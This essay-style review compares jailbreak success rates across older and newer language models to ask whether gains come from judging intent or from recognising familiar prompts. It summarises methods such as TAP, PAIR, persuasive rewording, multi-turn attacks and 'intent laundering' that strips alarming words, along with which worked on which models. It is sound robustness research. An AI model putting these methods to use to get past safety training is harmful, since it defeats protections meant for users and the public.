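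The case that newer models are just recognising known jailbreaks rests on jailbreaks that do worse than plain requests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known role-play prompts on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with five tries per request. The best of them succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none succeeded on more than 1%, while plain requests succeeded on 7% and 5%. Luo and Han think safety training against fixed personas is probably the cause. But a model that judges intent well might also treat an obvious jailbreak as a sign of bad intent, so the result doesn't rule out better judgement.

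Some newer models resist fresh attacks much better while refusing fewer harmless requests, which suggests they have become better at judging which requests are harmful. If they were simply more cautious, they would refuse more harmless requests too. If they had only learned to recognise old prompts, fresh attacks would work about as often as before.

The two explanations make different predictions.

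| Test on the newer model | Recognition of familiar prompts | Better judgement of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks | About as successful as on the old model | Less successful, whatever their style |
| Saved prompts, reworded | Many work again | Most still fail |
| Queries needed per success | About the same | More |

No published study appears to have run all three tests on a recent model and its predecessor, but several studies have compared fixed prompts with fresh attacks on the same model.

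### PAIR on models from late 2025

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested models with fixed jailbreak prompts and with PAIR, and also measured how often the models refused harmless requests. They published resistance scores, which the table converts into attack success rates. Their leaderboard uses names such as GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, but an appendix shows that most of the models listed under such names were the companies' smaller ones.

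| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 95% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1% | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 4% | 18% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3% | 77% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1% | 62% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 80% | 6% |

The Grok and Gemini results fit the recognition explanation. These models refused nearly all the fixed jailbreaks, but PAIR still succeeded on most requests. Part of the gap may come from PAIR getting several attempts at each request.

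The two Claude models fit the judgement explanation better. Between the older model and Haiku 4.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 59% to 4%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 18%, although Haiku 4.5 refused more often on two of the four sets of harmless requests. The whole-number scores suggest that the PAIR test used about 100 requests. If so, the fall in PAIR's success rate is far too large to be chance.

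This gain barely showed up in tests with the fixed jailbreaks. They succeeded only about 1% of the time on the older Haiku, so their success rate could hardly fall further. Old prompts that have stopped working can therefore hide a real improvement, although testers usually worry that old prompts will exaggerate a new model's robustness.

The GPT-5 mini result is harder to interpret. PAIR succeeded on 25% of requests, compared with 95% for GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini also refused twice as many harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests in general. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, not a direct replacement for GPT-4o.

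A fall in PAIR's success rate could come from a patch for one style of attack. Developers have known about PAIR since 2023, and its prompts may be similar enough for a model to learn to refuse them, as GPT-3.5 learned to refuse past-tense rewordings. On GPT-5.1, Fang and colleagues' rebuilt version of TAP never succeeded, but another attack succeeded on 94% of requests.

Luo and Han found a similar difference on Claude Sonnet 4. TAP succeeded on 17% of requests with a limit of 80 queries, while a fixed template called SeqBreak succeeded on 60% with a limit of 36. If TAP's success rate was low because Sonnet 4 had become better at judging intent, SeqBreak's should have been low too. The result also shows that a fixed template can be a stronger test than refined prompts.

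Their direct-request baseline, which had the same query limit as TAP, changes the comparison between older and newer GPT models.

| Target | Plain requests, 80 tries | TAP, 80 queries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 78% | 11 points |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 36% | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 17% | 8 points |

TAP's success rate fell by more than half between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but this may not reflect a deeper gain. On GPT-3.5, repeating the plain request worked almost as well as TAP, so most of the fall could come from GPT-4o refusing plain requests more consistently rather than from better resistance to TAP's rewriting.

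### PAIR and TAP on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

The largest test of attacker loops on more recent models is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

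Two of the attacks tested do not use the target's replies. H4RM3L applies six fixed disguises to each request, and PAP has a language model rewrite each request once to make it more persuasive.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises (H4RM3L) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR, part of the requests | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
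| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Fixed disguises have lower success rates partly because of how Franco counted attempts. Franco counted each of a request's six disguised versions as a separate attempt, but counted a TAP run once, however many queries it sent. If every successful disguise had worked on a different request, the disguises would have succeeded on 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. TAP would still have succeeded at least eight times as often on both models.

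This is again consistent with recognition of familiar formats, but fresh attacks also have low success rates. Mehrotra and colleagues' TAP runs succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude 3 Opus in 2024, compared with 8.5% for Opus 4.8 in Franco's test. These rates cannot safely be compared because the requests, attacker, judges and search size all differed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the average success rate of the same eight attacks ranged from 20.0% to 68.3% depending on the scoring method alone.

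Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 allow a fairer comparison, because Franco attacked both with the same attacker model, requests and judges. TAP's success rate fell from 8.5% to 5.0%, and PAP's fell from 3.0% to 0.4%. These falls are too large to be chance. PAIR's rate also fell, but neither PAIR campaign covered every subcategory, so its two rates come from different mixtures of requests.

Much of the fall in TAP's success rate coincided with empty replies. Across the TAP and PAP attempts, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91% of the time and Fable 5 only 56%. Among prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes largely from refusing to engage.

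That is a reasonable description, but the advantage is still real. An attacker who gets an empty reply has failed, whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. Counting only answered prompts also removes a different set of prompts for each model, and for Fable 5 that set may include the most plainly harmful ones. The result suggests that better judgement inside the model may not be the cause of the advantage, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 is as easy to attack as Opus 4.8.

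Fable 5.1 then lost much of the improvement, as GPT-3.5 did after version 1106. The change was greatest for PAP, whose success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then, and argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all success rates by about the same factor. That isn't certain, because PAP gets only one rewrite and so depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while TAP can recover from a bad first attempt. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco acknowledges that nobody has done so.

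### Gains in some subjects but not others

The changes look like patches in some categories and deeper gains in others, which overall success rates don't show. These are TAP's rates for four of Franco's ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
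| Information and political | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |

Cybersecurity shows the clearest deeper gain in these studies. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the success rates of three fresh attacks fell from 11.4% to 0.6% (TAP), from 18.5% to 0.3% (PAIR) and from 7.0% to zero (PAP). Most of the gain remained in Fable 5.1 despite the newer attacker.

It still isn't clear that Fable 5 judges cybersecurity requests better. A deeper robustness gain can come from a filter, extra caution or better judgement, and a filter that blocked most conversations about hacking would also stop all three attacks. Franco did not measure how many harmless requests the models refused. That figure would help show whether the defence mainly stops harmful requests or blocks many harmless ones too.

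Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, also found a gain confined to one subject. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. An expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, which would look like a major improvement to someone testing only biology. In the other four fields, including chemistry and cybersecurity, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

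### Multi-turn attacks

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco security researchers Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Their results cover 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could change its approach after each reply.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
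| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The first two rows show that a single-turn test can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.4 resisted about 97% of single prompts but only 75% of multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models need more protection. The result is in the same direction as most of the other evidence, but the gap doesn't measure how much better PAIR would do than its saved prompts.

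PAIR refines a prompt that works by itself, while a multi-turn attack can use everything said earlier in the conversation. Cisco's single prompts were also not old PAIR prompts, and Cisco chose them partly for their high success rates. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If five independent messages each had a 2.19% chance of success, at least one would succeed 10.5% of the time, close to the multi-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker would need about ten messages at 2.74% each to reach the multi-turn rate for GPT-5.4.

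Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate of all 15 models, but about a third of the single prompts worked on it. A set of prompts chosen for their effectiveness can therefore be a harder test than an adaptive attack. If low success with fixed prompts always came from recognition, adaptive attacks should be at least as strong as fixed ones on every model, but they were weaker on all three Nova models.

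*AgentDyn* (2026) provides another exception, from prompt injection. Attacks hand-designed for each scenario succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best standard templates reached 0.4%, 5.0% and 0.9%. An adaptive attack can fail because it is weak, and an automated search might have done better.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran an attacker model against three recent models for up to ten rounds per conversation. The attacker succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and in one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. These samples are too small to rank the models, because two successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. The attacker also refused to write three of its prompts, all meant for Gemini, which made Gemini look slightly more resistant than it was.

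Three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply, so those prompts worked without refinement. This matters for the recognition explanation because it suggests that a prompt may only need to be new, not adapted to the target.

### Rewording without a search

If a model has only learned to recognise familiar wording, changing the words should restore much of an old prompt's success. The most direct test would be to reword saved PAIR prompts that fail on a newer model and try them again. The test would also need to include the old model, because rewording can spoil a prompt, as synonym substitution did in JailbreakBench's tests. None of the studies here did this, but two come close.

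In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) reworded plain harmful requests to remove alarming language while trying to keep their intent. Across ten models, the average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. When they added a loop that revised failed attempts, the success rate reached at least 90% on every model, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

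These results are strong evidence that those models did not reliably judge intent. If they had, removing a few alarming words should not have made so much difference. However, the rewording also changed the setting of some requests, so a reply could answer the new version without helping with the original. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of drift can greatly inflate success rates. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, which sells AI training and testing data that competes with the public datasets they criticise.

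Timm and colleagues tested something closer to reworded jailbreaks. They rewrote 67 mostly published techniques in their own words and combined them in new ways. They did not copy public prompts because they assumed companies had patched the exact wording, but they did not measure how well the originals worked.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations |
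|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Known techniques in new words were very effective against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the recognition explanation predicts. New wording was not enough against GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, so their defences must cover more than particular prompts, at least in the five fields tested (cybersecurity and four kinds of mass-casualty weapon).

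The zero for Fable 5 is consistent with TAP's 5.0% success rate in Franco's test. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that refine prompts against the target, such as PAIR and TAP, and required a single jailbreak to work on most requests in a field. In Franco's test, TAP could write a different prompt for each request. In cybersecurity, which both studies covered, TAP succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5.

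### Query cost

Better judgement should make successful jailbreaks harder to find. The simplest measure, the number of queries in successful runs, does not show this for recent Claude models. Franco's TAP runs had three rounds, and about half of the successes came in the first (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These totals don't exactly match the numbers of successes the judges confirmed. As in ADVERSA, the first-round prompts were new to the target but not yet refined against it.

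The early successes suggest that a few requests are easy to jailbreak with almost any new wording, while most resist the whole search. An update could make many of the easy requests resistant, yet the average number of queries per successful run would stay low because it leaves out requests where the search fails.

Counting the failed runs gives a different result. TAP needed about 12 runs per confirmed success on Opus 4.8, 20 on Fable 5 and 11 on Fable 5.1. The number rose by about 70% with Fable 5 and then fell to slightly below the Opus 4.8 level, though the newer attacker may explain some of the fall.

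Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak with random combinations cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could calculate only a lower bound for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, because they never found a universal jailbreak for either model.

All these figures are averages over many requests, so they measure the effort required of an attacker who would accept an answer to any of them. An attacker who wants one particular answer may get it in the first round. If the request belongs to the resistant group, they may never get it, however many times they run the same attack.
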